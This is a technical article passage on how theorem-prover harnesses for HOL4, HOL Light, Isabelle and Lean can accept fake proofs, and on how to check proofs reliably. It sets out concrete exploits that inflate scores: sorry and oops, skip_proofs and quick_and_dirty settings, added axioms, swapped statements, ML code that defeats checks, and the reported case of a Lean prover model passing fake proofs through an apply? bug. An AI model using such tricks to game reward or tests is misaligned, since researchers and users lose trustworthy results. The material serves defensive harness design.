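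The researchers also left basic library theorems that some tactics depend on out of the evaluation, because a tactic could prove such a theorem by using the theorem itself. The kernel doesn't detect this kind of circular reasoning. The proof would run correctly in a session where the theorem already exists, but it would not show that the program could have proved the theorem from earlier ones.

### TacticToe and the tactics in its library

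TacticToe, a prover for HOL4 (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2018), proved 39% of 7,902 library theorems with five seconds for each. The best single strategy of HOL4's hammer, the counterpart of Isabelle's Sledgehammer, proved 32% in the same time.

A longer paper, also from 2018, describes an improved version. Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2018), in *TacticToe*, recorded the tactics that people had used in HOL4's library, along with the goal to which each applied. For a new goal, TacticToe looks up similar goals and tries the tactics that worked on them. It also replaces lists of theorems in the recorded code with its own choice of 16. From this human tactic, for example,

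```
ASM_REWRITE_TAC [MAP, APPEND]
```

it keeps `ASM_REWRITE_TAC` and can supply theorems that suit the new goal. It arranges its attempts in a search tree and spends more time on branches that look promising. With 60 seconds per theorem, it proved 66.4% of 7,164 theorems, while the automatic prover E proved 34.5%. Together they proved 69.0%.

TacticToe learned mainly from human proofs and not from a reward. When the researchers also let it learn from the proofs it found, its success rate rose by less than one percent. They evaluated it during a rebuild of the library. TacticToe attempted each theorem just before HOL4 ran the human proof, so it couldn't use the target theorem or any later one. All the proofs it found also worked when HOL4 reran them.

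TacticToe's actions are pieces of Standard ML code that library authors have already used, so it could use `cheat` only if a recorded proof contained it. Its method for removing redundant tactics could then have made `cheat` more common. For each recorded goal, TacticToe compares the original tactic with others from similar goals. A tactic qualifies as a replacement if every subgoal it leaves is also among the original's subgoals, and TacticToe keeps the qualifying tactic that appears most often in its database. Because `cheat` leaves no subgoals, it always qualifies. TacticToe would choose it wherever it was already the most frequent qualifying tactic, and each choice would add another entry for it to the database.

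The success rate of 66.4% suggests that this did not happen, since `cheat` would have solved every goal on which TacticToe tried it. But it could happen to anyone who trains a similar system on an unfinished HOL4 project. Checking the theorems' tags would reveal the problem, but rerunning the finished proofs would not, because `cheat` would succeed again.

*Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (2021) raised TacticToe's success rate on the full library with a learned estimate of whether a goal is provable. TacticToe could then also suggest how to begin a proof it could not finish.

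### TacticZero and rewards for partial progress

In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network for HOL4 without showing it any human proofs. At each step the network chooses a goal, one of nine tactics and the tactic's arguments. The tactics are `drule`, `irule`, `fs`, `metis_tac`, `rw`, `simp`, `Induct_on`, `eq_tac` and `strip_tac`. Arguments are earlier theorems or, for induction, variables in the goal. The network can also return to an earlier point in the proof and try another route.

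None of these tactics can end a proof by assuming the goal, and the network cannot write code, so it could not use `cheat`, `mk_thm` or `new_axiom`. HOL4 stops any tactic that runs longer than 0.1 seconds, and the program treats the timeout as a failed step.

An attempt succeeds when no goals are left. It fails after 50 steps. The network received these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem with an above-average success rate in earlier attempts | 5 |
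| Proof of any other theorem | 15 |
| Failed attempt | −5 |
| Step that creates new subgoals | 0.1 |
| Step that solves a subgoal | 0.2 |
| Any other step | −0.1 |

The small rewards help the network learn from attempts that don't reach a proof, but they also let it earn something without one. Suppose it can't prove a theorem but can create new subgoals at all 50 steps. It then gets

50 × 0.1 − 5 = 0

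whereas an attempt in which no step works gets −10. The training method also gives slightly less weight to later rewards. Because the penalty comes at the end, this raises the first total from 0 to about 0.9. On a theorem it cannot prove, the network is therefore better off creating pointless subgoals than doing nothing.

Wu and colleagues introduced the penalty to reduce this risk. They also expected that a tactic applied repeatedly to the same goal would eventually change nothing and reduce the reward by 0.1 per step. A quick proof still receives a much higher reward. Pointless subgoals also couldn't improve the published result, which counts only complete proofs.

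In that test, TacticZero proved 132 of 268 theorems it had not seen in training. HOL4's hammers with E, Vampire and Z3 proved 112 between them. The two groups shared only 61 theorems, so the approaches complemented each other. The researchers had selected theorems known to be provable with the nine tactics, which makes the result hard to compare with TacticToe's 66.4% success rate on the library.

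TacticZero also stored its successful proofs. If it later failed on a theorem it had once proved, the training program replayed one of the five most recent proofs of that theorem. This helps when the network finds a difficult proof by luck. If the proof check were faulty, replay would also train the network again on a false proof it had found only once.

### Free-form scripts from language models

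Language models can write a complete proof as text, which gives them far more freedom than choosing from a list of nine or 41 tactics. Most experiments with this approach have used other provers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) includes HOL4 and HOL Light in its overview of proof assistants, but the recent progress it describes is in systems based on type theory, such as Lean. There seem to be few published experiments in which language models write free-form HOL Light or HOL4 scripts, so there is little evidence about how their harnesses check success.

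Such a harness would be vulnerable to every shortcut described above. For HOL Light, it would have to look up the theorem by name, compare its assumptions and conclusion with the target, and compare the list of axioms with the list from before the attempt. For HOL4, it would check the theorem's tag instead of the axiom list. It should run these checks with functions it saved before loading the script, since OCaml and Standard ML let a script redefine existing names. Hostile code in the same process could still defeat the checks, as Adams warned about HOL Light.

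The safest restriction, which the earlier experiments used, is for the harness to parse the model's answer itself and accept only a small language of named tactics and theorems. Wu and colleagues wanted to let a future version of TacticZero write its own terms as arguments. HOL4's notation for terms lets a user insert ML expressions, so the harness would then have to reject these before passing a term to HOL4.

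Two options in HOL4's Trindemossen-2 release, announced in August 2025 (Michael N., 2025), can make a harness more reliable. `--noconfig` stops HOL4 from reading configuration files in the user's home directory. Without it, a model that can write files there might affect later runs. With `-z`, a special character marks the end of each input. Otherwise HOL4 uses a heuristic based on semicolons to detect when an input is complete, which could lead a harness to match a response with the wrong command.

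The only bug that the announcement lists as fixed is a tactic that could loop forever. It mentions no soundness fix.

### What Candle's theorem covers

Candle, the verified clone of HOL Light, addresses the weakness that Adams described. Besides the mutable strings that HOL Zero guards against, *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes OCaml's object magic, which lets a program bypass the type system that protects theorems. Candle avoids both problems because it runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML whose behavior has an exact mathematical definition.

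According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle's correctness theorem covers every fact that the program exports, meaning only what it writes to a special output channel that the kernel controls. A user sends a theorem to this channel by calling `Kernel.print_thm`, which also prints the theorem's logical context.

The guarantee doesn't cover other output, so a program running in Candle can still print "2 + 2 = 5" as ordinary text. By default, the special channel also goes to standard output, so a harness that searches there for the target theorem could reward a printed imitation, even though the correctness theorem holds. CakeML has instructions for redirecting the channel by editing a C function and rebuilding the program. The harness can then read theorems from a place that ordinary printing doesn't write to.

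Users must also still trust things outside Candle, such as the processor, the operating system, the C code that connects Candle to it, and HOL4's kernel, which checked the correctness proof. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, nobody expects to prove the soundness of higher-order logic within that logic alone. *Developments in Formal Proofs* notes that such a proof needs an additional axiom.

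Candle is close enough to HOL Light to be usable for real work. It reads the same variant of OCaml's syntax, and the CakeML project maintains a copy of HOL Light's files with changes where Candle needs them. Candle also has a kernel function for fast calculation inside proofs, which Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues describe in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*. They proved the function sound for Candle, a proof that Isabelle's `eval` lacks, and then also implemented it in HOL4.

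Using Candle in a harness would remove most of the doubt about whether a theorem is valid. The harness would still have to compare the definitions in the printed context with those in the task.

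## How Isabelle training and evaluation programs score a proof

The HOL Light and HOL4 experiments prevented shortcuts by limiting the program to a fixed list of tactics. The Isabelle systems Thor, Baldur, and *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* instead let a language model write proof text. That text can contain `sorry`, `oops` or any other command, so the harness has to determine from Isabelle's response whether the model has proved anything.

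### Sending a proof to PISA step by step

Thor and Baldur both use PISA, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)* as software that supports automated proof search and includes a setup for evaluating automated agents. Another program, such as a Python script, connects to a running Isabelle session through gRPC, a standard way for one program to call functions in another. The researchers also used PISA to extract human proofs as training data.

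People use the name PISA for both the software and the theorems extracted with it. In a forum discussion of Baldur that Josephson (2023) started, Kevin Lacker asked where the "PISA" dataset was, since the paper that Baldur cited did not seem to contain the word. Lacker then found it in the software's repository. Two papers that report a PISA score therefore take their theorems from the same source, but may use different tests for success.

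PISA works like a prompt. The client sends a piece of text, Isabelle runs it, and the client gets the result before it sends the next piece. Suppose the harness has sent the statement `lemma swap: "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"`, and Isabelle now has one open goal. The table shows what happens after five possible answers from the model:

| Answer | Error | Open goals | Isabelle has left the proof | Theorem stored |
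|---|---|---|---|---|
| `apply (rule impI)` | No | 1 | No | No |
| `apply blast` | No | 0 | No | No |
| `by blast` | No | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| `sorry` | No | 0 | Yes | Yes, marked |
| `oops` | No | 0 | Yes | No |

A harness that checks only for errors would accept all five answers, including `apply (rule impI)`, which only moves *A* ∧ *B* into the assumptions. Counting open goals rules out that answer but still accepts `apply blast`, which is harmless because the harness can add the missing `done` itself. The harness has to look up the theorem and its oracle marks to distinguish `by blast` from `sorry` and `oops`, because they don't differ in the number of open goals or in whether the proof has ended.

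This lookup is possible because PISA builds on *scala isabelle*, Dominique Unruh's library for controlling an Isabelle process from a Scala program. The program can handle Isabelle's formulas and theorems as its own data and run ML code in the process. A harness based on this library can compare the stored theorem with the target directly instead of searching printed text for signs of success. Its developers only need to keep the model's answers from reaching the function that runs ML code.

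They also need to check that each step really is a single step. Suppose the model answers the goal above with this line:

```
oops lemma swap: "True" by simp
```

If the harness passes the whole line to Isabelle, Isabelle abandons the target, proves something trivial and stores it under the target's name. Isabelle reports no error, no goal is open, Isabelle is no longer in proof mode, and the theorem `swap` exists without an oracle mark. The harness can detect that the model has proved `True` only by comparing the stored theorem's statement with the target's. A filter that rejects steps equal to `oops` would miss this step because it contains more than that word.

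### Steps, outlines and whole proofs

Thor's model writes a proof one step at a time. The harness gets a response from Isabelle after each step, and if the step fails, the search can go back and try another. The harness can also check each step before it runs, so forbidden commands are easy to block.

Baldur's model writes a whole proof, so the harness gets responses to many commands. A harness that reads only the last response would accept Weisberger's "proof" that every number equals its successor, which had an error in the middle but none on the last command. A step-by-step system avoids this mistake almost automatically, provided that Isabelle has finished each step before the next one starts.

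In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, the model writes an outline, and automatic tools fill in the steps. A harness for such a system can put `sorry` into every gap, as people do in top-down development, and run the outline once before working for minutes on each gap. The even-square lemma shown earlier would pass this test with two gaps still open, so the harness must use a pass only to decide whether to continue, not to score the proof. If a programmer uses the same "success" value for this test and for a finished proof, the model earns a reward for any outline whose last step follows from the others. The model can easily write such an outline by stating the conclusion itself as the second-to-last step.

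In all three designs, the program can finish by writing the complete proof into a new theory and running a batch build. This takes longer than reading a response from a live session, but the harness needs to do it only for attempts that appear to have succeeded. If 1% of 300,000 attempts pass the quick test, the harness has to build 3,000 theories.

### Filtering for forbidden words

A faster check is to reject every answer that contains `sorry` or `oops`. A program can do this before it starts Isabelle, and the check stops the most obvious exploits.

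A simple search for these words also rejects good proofs:

```
lemma swap: "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
  (* no sorry needed here *)
  by blast
```

The proof is complete, and the word appears only in a comment. A proof that cites a lemma named `sorry_free` would fail in the same way, and so would Kubota's file with its `check_sorry` command. If the filter ignores case, it could also reject a security protocol theory whose rule for accidental key leaks is named `Oops`. Searching Isabelle's output for "error" can similarly reject proofs of theorems about error-correcting codes, because Isabelle prints the goal, which contains the word.

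Programmers may try to repair the filter by deleting comments first. This is harder than it looks. Isabelle comments start with `(*` and end with `*)`, but `(*)` is also how users write multiplication as a function. Consider these two lines from a proof:

```
have "fold (*) xs 1 = m" sorry
have "fold (*) ys 1 = n" by simp
```

A naive program treats the first `(*` as the start of a comment and deletes everything up to the next `*)`, which is in the second line. This also deletes the `sorry`, so the filter finds nothing. A model could write such lines by accident. The harness can avoid the problem by splitting the text into commands with Isabelle's own parser, which treats the symbol as part of a quoted formula.

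Even a filter that reads the text perfectly will miss many false proofs. The next table assumes a harness that filters for the two words and then accepts any answer for which Isabelle has reported no error:

| Answer | Harness | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof with the word "sorry" in a comment | Rejects | Accept |
| Proof that uses an unfinished lemma from the benchmark's own file | Accepts | Reject |
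| Failed `by simp` while the option `skip_proofs` is on | Accepts | Reject |
| Proof from a false axiom that the model added | Accepts | Reject |
| `by simp` in an endless loop, if the harness stops waiting | Accepts | Reject |

In the last four rows, the fault is in another file, in an option, in a command that the filter doesn't look for, or in the harness's timing. Adding `axiomatization` to the filter's word list would catch one more row. For the unfinished lemma, the harness has to check the theorem's oracle marks, because the model's text is an ordinary proof.

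Training can also push a model from exploits that the filter catches to exploits that it misses. If answers with `sorry` always get 0 and answers that cite a false library lemma get 1, the model learns to avoid `sorry` and look for false lemmas. In that case, a drop in the number of answers containing `sorry` is not evidence that the model has become more honest.

There seems to be no published account of a model trained with Isabelle that earned reward through one of these gaps. The lack of reports is little evidence of how often it has happened, because a harness that misses an exploit records a success. The exploit then appears in a paper only as a better score, unless somebody examines the accepted proofs, as two researchers did for Lean.

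### An audit of accepted proofs in Lean

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) studies three language models trained to write Lean proofs, mainly to compare two ways of getting proofs from the same model. In plain sampling, the model independently writes a fixed number of complete proofs for each problem. Tree search divides the same number of attempts among different plans for the proof.

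With 32 attempts per problem, the search works as follows:

1. It picks a plan, favoring plans that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried.
2. A model suggests four ways to continue the plan, each a sentence in plain English.
3. A model acting as a critic rates each suggestion five times, and the program averages the ratings.
4. For each suggestion, the prover model writes two complete Lean proofs.
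5. A server compiles the proofs and looks for `sorry`.

Four rounds of this give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 proofs. The reward for a suggestion is

*r* = *c* + *k*/*S*

where *c* is the critic's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, *S* is the number of proofs and *k* is the number that the server accepted. So if the critic gives a suggestion 0.6 and the server accepts one of its two proofs, the reward is 1.1. A rival suggestion with a rating of 0.8 and no accepted proof gets 0.8. If the accepted proof is fake, the first suggestion should have received only 0.6, and the search now favors the wrong plan.

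After the experiment, Vamshi and Yang added the command `#print axioms` to every proof that the server had accepted, and compiled it again. They removed a proof if the theorem depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind Lean's `sorry`. Only one of the three models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had produced such proofs, and only on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a mathematics competition for undergraduates. These are its results on the 659 problems:

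| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The removed solutions make up 31% to 44% of each score, and removing them also changes the comparisons people use such scores to make. Before the audit, quadrupling the number of attempts in plain sampling appeared to solve five more problems, but the real gain was one. With tree search, DeepSeek's model appeared to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, another of the three, 27 to 26 with 32 attempts and 44 to 36 with 128. None of Goedel's solutions depended on `sorryAx`, so after the audit Goedel led 26 to 16 and 36 to 25.

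The fake proofs used `apply?`, a Lean command that searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal, and did not contain the word `sorry`. DeepSeek's technical report had already described a fault in Lean 4.9.0 that, under certain conditions, let `apply?` close a goal without proving it and without leaving the usual sign. Vamshi and Yang found that such proofs still passed in Lean 4.15.0, the version they used.

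One of Vamshi and Yang's examples concerns towers of powers of 2, such as 2, 2² and 2 to the power of 2². The problem is to show that for every *n* ≥ 2, the towers of height *n* and *n* − 1 leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. The model's answer looks like a normal induction, with a base case, an inductive step and some lines that combine them. In the inductive step, the model tries a series of automatic methods, each inside a `try` that ignores failure, and the last is `apply?`. Lean accepts the proof, but it no longer compiled when they removed the `apply?`.

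The researchers knew from DeepSeek's report that `apply?` and certain lemmas about the sizes of infinite sets often appeared in these proofs. They searched for these signs to find suspicious attempts, but didn't remove proofs for containing them, since a legitimate proof can contain both. They also ran the axiom check on proofs with neither sign. Using a word search to choose which proofs to examine more closely is better than how most filters use it.

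It is unclear whether the tree search encouraged the exploit. The reward formula gives it a way to do so, and the search produced more fake solutions than plain sampling, but it also found more real ones. With 32 attempts, 31% of the solutions from plain sampling were fake, compared with 41% from the search. With 128 attempts, the shares were 44% and 43%. The researchers do not blame the search, which seems right given these figures, especially as each comes from a single run on the benchmark.

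The other benchmarks are weaker evidence of good behavior than they may appear. On one of the two physics collections, the model produced attempts with the suspicious pattern on only 1 of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model did not know physics well enough to set up the situation in which the trick works. If so, it might have cheated more often if it had known more physics.

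### What carries over to Isabelle

The fault in `apply?` has no direct counterpart in Isabelle, because the nearest equivalent, `sledgehammer`, never closes a goal itself. DeepSeek's 44% also can't be used to predict what an Isabelle model would do. All three models in the audit come from projects that used the prover's verdicts in training, but only one produced fake proofs that passed. Whether a model learns a particular trick may depend on a few lucky attempts early in training.

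But an Isabelle harness can easily make the mistake that let these proofs through. The server searched the source text for a word and missed a gap that came from a tool the text called. In Isabelle, the gap can come from a lemma that the text cites, as in the table above, and a word search misses that too. Both provers record what a theorem depends on, so a harness can find the gap by checking that record.

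Reading that record takes more work in Isabelle than in Lean. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so a single command shows both skipped proofs and added axioms. A developer who copies the Lean audit by running `thm_oracles` on every accepted Isabelle proof would catch the equivalent of DeepSeek's exploit but miss added axioms.

A training harness also has to run the audit before it assigns the reward. Vamshi and Yang corrected their scores after the search had finished, which is enough for a published table but too late for training. If developers had kept one accepted proof for each problem that DeepSeek's model solved in 128 plain attempts, at least 8 of the 18 new training examples would have been fake.

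Comparisons between models also require the same version of the prover. Vamshi and Yang cite measurements by Gu and colleagues in which the same Lean model solved 90% of a benchmark with an older version of Lean's mathematical library and 80% with a newer one. Isabelle users have another reason to record the release, because Isabelle2025-1 changed which proofs a batch build accepts as well as which ones work.

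### Agents that edit whole projects

A benchmark problem usually requires one proof of a statement that someone else wrote. AI agents now also write entire formalizations, including the definitions and the final theorem. Paulson gives the example of Josef Urban, who started in November and by January had formalized a large part of James Munkres's textbook *Topology* with the help of ChatGPT or Claude. The formalization was 130,000 lines long and written in Megalodon, a prover based on set theory. Versions in HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL followed. The slides describe the method as "a long-running feedback loop", so the prover's responses guided the work for weeks.

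For Isabelle, such a loop needs a connection between the agent and the prover. Kevin Kappelmann wrote one called PIDE MCP. PIDE stands for Prover IDE, and MCP for Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents use outside tools. According to Traytel, PIDE MCP gives an agent much the same live view of Isabelle that people have in the editor. Kappelmann and Traytel both work on Copilots for Isabelle, a project to make Isabelle easier for AI agents to use.

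Traytel wanted to see how long Claude could work on its own, and chose a subject he knew little about so that he would not be tempted to check on it every hour. He picked *Relative arbitrage problem under eigenvalue lower bounds*, a recent article with a fairly short proof, by his second cousin Misha Shkolnikov with Jou-Hua Lai and H. Mete Soner. The prompt was little more than a request to formalize the article in Isabelle using PIDE MCP. After that, he mainly encouraged Claude to keep going, and sometimes suggested looking in the Archive of Formal Proofs before formalizing a new concept.

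Claude Fable 5 wrote as much of the proof as its usage limits allowed. When it reached them, Claude Opus 5 continued from the existing proof and Fable's notes and plans. They worked almost without a break for three weeks and averaged nearly 5,000 lines a day. Traytel has published the finished theories, so anyone can build them and inspect the main theorem's oracles and axioms.

A project like this needs that inspection more than a benchmark does, even if the agent is honest. A model that takes over from another may rely on the notes. If these list a lemma as proved when it still ends in `sorry`, which the live view accepts, thousands of later lines can depend on that lemma. The agent may also stop before the work is complete, and Traytel often had to tell Claude to continue.

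An agent that can edit the whole project can also change what the build accepts. For example, the agent may set `quick_and_dirty` in the ROOT file to get past a build failure caused by an unfinished lemma in a part of the project it isn't working on. This is reasonable as a temporary workaround, but if the agent forgets to remove the setting, the final build will succeed even if proofs still contain `sorry`.

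There is also no stored target to compare the result with. In Traytel's experiment, Claude had to formalize the article's main theorem, whose statement he calls rather complex, and the concepts it uses in Isabelle. A reader has to follow those definitions to know what Claude proved. Traytel's advice about the Archive helps here, because a definition that other people already use needs less scrutiny than one the agent has just written. It also helps that the article's authors are alive and know exactly what the theorem is supposed to say.

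Kappelmann, Traytel and others had tried a smaller project earlier in the year, on a subject they knew very well. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) is about how to achieve Pollack-consistency, which means that Isabelle reads back the same formula it printed. For example, the two constants in the pair (*c*, *d*) can each have any type, but in this formula they have the same type α. If Isabelle prints just (*c*, *d*), it reads them back with two unrelated types. It therefore has to print some types, but as few as possible, so that people can still read the formula.

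The algorithm that Sledgehammer uses for its Isar proofs starts with a type on every part of the formula and keeps removing those it does not need. Its designers had described it only informally, so there was no exact statement of what it should achieve. This made the statement itself part of the task, and the researchers approached it from two sides:

1. A human expert wrote definitions and proofs on paper.
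2. An AI agent did the same without seeing the expert's version.
3. Another agent turned both versions into Isabelle theories.
4. The expert noticed that part of the agent's version was a case of a standard problem, and the agent revised the theory accordingly.

All the agents used Claude Opus 4.6. The work succeeded after a few human reviews, and the researchers wrote no Isabelle code themselves. They call Claude a capable companion, "although not logically infallible". The two versions gave them a check that Traytel lacked in the financial project. If a person and an agent separately arrive at much the same definition of correct printing, it is less likely that either has misunderstood the problem. However, both started from the same informal description and could have repeated a mistake in it.

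The project also shows how much a proved theorem can differ from the program people use. While studying the algorithm, Kappelmann and colleagues found that Isabelle2025-2 does print the pair above as (*c*, *d*), without the types. The fault was in an optimization, a shortcut that makes the program faster. The proofs cover a simplified algorithm without the optimizations, so they would still be valid if nobody had noticed the fault. The researchers corrected the program separately and set up automatic tests for it. They plan to extend the proofs to the optimizations.

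## Checking an Isabelle proof from an untrusted source

An Isabelle harness can stop nearly all of these exploits by running every answer through a fixed series of checks. The order matters because a theory that Isabelle has already loaded can change the notation and settings that a later check relies on. The procedure below is for a task with one target theorem and uses Isabelle2026, the version now on Isabelle's installation page.

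### Files the model cannot edit

The harness keeps a ROOT file and three theories in a directory of its own:

```
session Check = HOL +
  options [timeout = 600]
  theories
    Task
    Answer
    Verdict
```

`Task` contains the definitions and the target statement. `Answer` contains the model's proof, below a header and a lemma line that the harness writes. `Verdict` contains the harness's tests. In `Task`, one line of ML stores the target:

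```
ML ‹val wanted = @{prop "∀n::nat. even (n * (n + 1))"}›
```

Isabelle turns the target statement into an internal formula before it reads anything from the model, so notation in the answer cannot change what the statement means.

The ROOT file needs the same protection, because one line in it can switch on `skip_proofs`, as an example by Makarius shows. Isabelle adds the options in the ROOT file to the ones it already has, so the harness can't rely on a command-line setting to cancel them. The option `condition` is also a risk, because it makes Isabelle process certain theories only if a given environment variable has a value. A model that could edit the ROOT file could name a variable that nobody sets. Isabelle would then skip `Verdict`, and the build would probably succeed because there was nothing left to fail.

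Isabelle also reads settings from outside the project. According to Isabelle's system manual, the variable `ISABELLE_BUILD_OPTIONS` supplies default options for every build, and a `ROOTS` file in the user's Isabelle directory can add sessions. The harness should set both itself.

### Commands on a list

Next, the harness uses Isabelle's parser to split the answer into commands and rejects it if any command or proof method is not on an allowed list. For a proof body, the list can be short, with commands like `have`, `show`, `obtain` and `by`, and methods like `simp`, `auto`, `blast` and `metis`. This also keeps out ML code, which could falsify the results of later checks.

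The list has to cover settings as well as commands, because Isar lets an author change a setting in the middle of a proof. For example, `using [[smt_oracle = true]]` can switch on the SMT oracle without a theory-level command. Makarius's notes on the Isabelle2026 release candidates mention "theory header options / conditions". A theory's header can apparently now do some of what used to require a ROOT file, which is another reason for the harness to write the header.

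### A fresh build in an isolated process

The harness then builds the session:

```
isabelle build -c -d task -o quick_and_dirty=false \
  -o skip_proofs=false Check
```

Here `-d` gives the directory that contains the ROOT file, and `-c` deletes earlier results for the session, which Isabelle might otherwise reuse. The option `-f` also rebuilds everything the session depends on, including HOL, which takes too long to do for every answer. The harness must not use `-n`, which skips the build and returns the stored status. Any exit status other than success, including from a timeout, means a reward of 0.

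Isabelle saves a finished session's state in a file called a heap image and loads that file when another session builds on it, so every answer starts from HOL's heap image. If an answer replaced this file, later builds would run on a prover that the model had altered. The `-c` option would not help because it leaves HOL's image in place. Using a new container for each answer is safer. A container is an isolated environment, and the harness deletes it after the check. Isabelle's developers provide a Docker image without a graphical interface for this release. The harness can run it without network access and give it only a read-only copy of HOL's heap image.

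### Testing the theorem itself

`Verdict` imports `Answer` and looks at the result:

```
ML ‹
  val found = @{thm Answer.target};
  val _ = if Thm.prop_of found aconv wanted then ()
          else error "wrong statement";
  val _ = if null (Thm_Deps.all_oracles [found]) then ()
          else error "oracle used";
›
```

The line that defines `found` fails if the theorem doesn't exist, for example because the answer was `oops`. The function `aconv` compares two internal formulas and ignores only the names of bound variables, so the way Isabelle prints the formulas doesn't affect the result. The last test makes the same check as `thm_oracles` but raises an error, whereas `thm_oracles` only prints a list, and the build succeeds whatever the list contains. A harness that uses `thm_oracles` has to read the list afterwards, with `isabelle build_log -v -T Check.Verdict Check`.

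A task that permits `eval` needs a non-empty list of allowed oracles. The harness should compare oracles by their full names. For example, the program Kubota posted in 2017 checks for `Pure.skip_proof` rather than `skip_proof`.

None of this detects an added axiom, so the harness also has to list all axioms at the end of `Task` and again in `Verdict`. If the answer contains only a proof, the two lists should be identical. If the model may write definitions, new entries will appear, and the harness has to match each one to a permitted definition. The harness can also turn on the `export_theory` option, which makes the build store the theory's content for programs outside the ML process to read.

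Names of ML functions change between releases, so the developers should try the whole procedure on answers that they know to be fake, one for each row of this table that the procedure is supposed to stop:

| Trick | What stops it | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the answer | Command list | Build; oracle test |
| `sorry` in a library lemma that the answer cites | Oracle test | Build, if it includes the library |
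| `oops` | Command list | Lookup of the theorem |
| `skip_proofs` in the ROOT file | The harness's own ROOT file | Oracle test |
| Failed or endless proof | Build | Nothing |
| False theorem from `normalization` or `smt_oracle` | Command list | Oracle test |
| Added axiom | Command list | Comparison of axioms |
| Easier statement under the right name | Comparison of formulas | Nothing |
| Misleading notation | Target stored before the answer | Command list |
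| ML code that falsifies the tests | Command list | Nothing in the same process |
| Contradictory assumptions in the task | Nothing | A person who reads the task |
| Bug in Isabelle's kernel | Nothing | A check of the proof in another program |

### The rules of the Archive of Formal Proofs

The Archive of Formal Proofs already accepts Isabelle theories from people its editors may not know. Its *Entry Submission* forbids the commands `sorry`, `back`, `sledgehammer` and `smt_oracle`. A linter checks most of the rules automatically. Authors must make sure that their entry builds with the current release, and every session needs a timeout that is a multiple of five minutes.

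Only some of these rules are about soundness. `back` makes Isabelle try the next possible result of a proof step, which is logically harmless but makes proofs fragile and hard to follow. A leftover call to `sledgehammer` is also logically harmless. The list of mandatory rules bans only one oracle by name and omits `eval`, `normalization`, `axiomatization` and ML code, all of which have legitimate uses in a library.

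These gaps are acceptable in the Archive because it works like a scientific journal. Referees read each submission, according to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *About* page, and authors put their names on their work. A harness that scores 300,000 attempts has no referees, so its developers shouldn't assume that the Archive's rules are strict enough for it.

### Lean's Comparator

Lean has a ready-made tool for this job, *Comparator*, which judges proofs from someone who may be trying to cheat. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built it for competitions in which language models write proofs. In December 2025, Rute urged people to try it on AI-written proofs, although he considered it a beta version at best (Rute 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?*). By July 2026, it was the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs, according to Lean's release notes.

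The person running the check supplies a challenge file, which states the theorem and may end the proof with `sorry`. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which limits where the program can write.
2. A separate program exports the results of both builds as data.
3. Comparator checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both exports.
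4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
5. It feeds the exported solution to Lean's kernel again and, if the user wants, to nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust.

Any code in the solution runs only in the sandbox. The process that makes the decision reads the exported data and never runs that code. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files, because Lean copies them straight into memory and a malicious file might be used to attack the checker.

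Comparator's guarantee assumes that the sandbox works, that at least one of the kernels it uses is correct, and that nobody compiled the solution beforehand, since that could have changed the challenge file. Comparator also can't judge whether an answer is useful. Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as a statement that should be "true" or "false" depending on whether a conjecture holds. A solver can fill in the conjecture and then prove it equivalent to itself, and Comparator will accept this. According to its instructions, users should check such definitions by other means.

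Isabelle seems to have no equivalent of Comparator. The system manual describes separate tools for building sessions, exporting data and reading logs, and the Archive has its linter, but each harness has to combine these itself. The `Verdict` theory above resembles Comparator's steps 3 and 4, but it runs in the process that has just loaded the answer, so it is only as reliable as the command list. To do what Comparator does in step 5, Isabelle would have to write out the whole proof for another program to check.

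### Proof terms and a verified checker

Isabelle can do this, although it normally doesn't store proofs. A proof term records each inference. In simplified form, the proof that *A* implies *A* is

`AbsP A (PBound 0)`

`AbsP A` means "assume *A*, and turn the assumption into a condition at the end", and `PBound 0` means "use the most recent assumption". A checker starts with the inner part, `PBound 0`, which proves *A* under the assumption *A*, so the whole term proves *A* ⟹ *A*. The constructor `AppP` combines a proof of *A* ⟹ *B* with a proof of *A* to get *B*. The checker computes what each part proves and rejects the proof if the condition of the first differs from the conclusion of the second.

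Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow introduced these proof terms and also wrote a checker, but it sent each step back through Isabelle's own kernel and so would have repeated the kernel's mistakes. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, did more. They defined the logic of Isabelle/Pure in about 300 lines, including type classes, which earlier descriptions had left out. Then they wrote a checker and proved in Isabelle/HOL that it is correct:

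check(Θ, *P*, *p*) ⟹ Θ, hyps(*P*) ⊢ *p*

Here Θ is a theory with its axioms, *P* is a proof term, *p* is the statement it is supposed to prove, and hyps(*P*) are the assumptions that *P* uses. If the checker accepts, *p* follows in the defined logic. This approach checks individual proofs instead of verifying the kernel, because the kernel's developers have optimized it for speed and it runs several threads at once, which had already caused one soundness problem.

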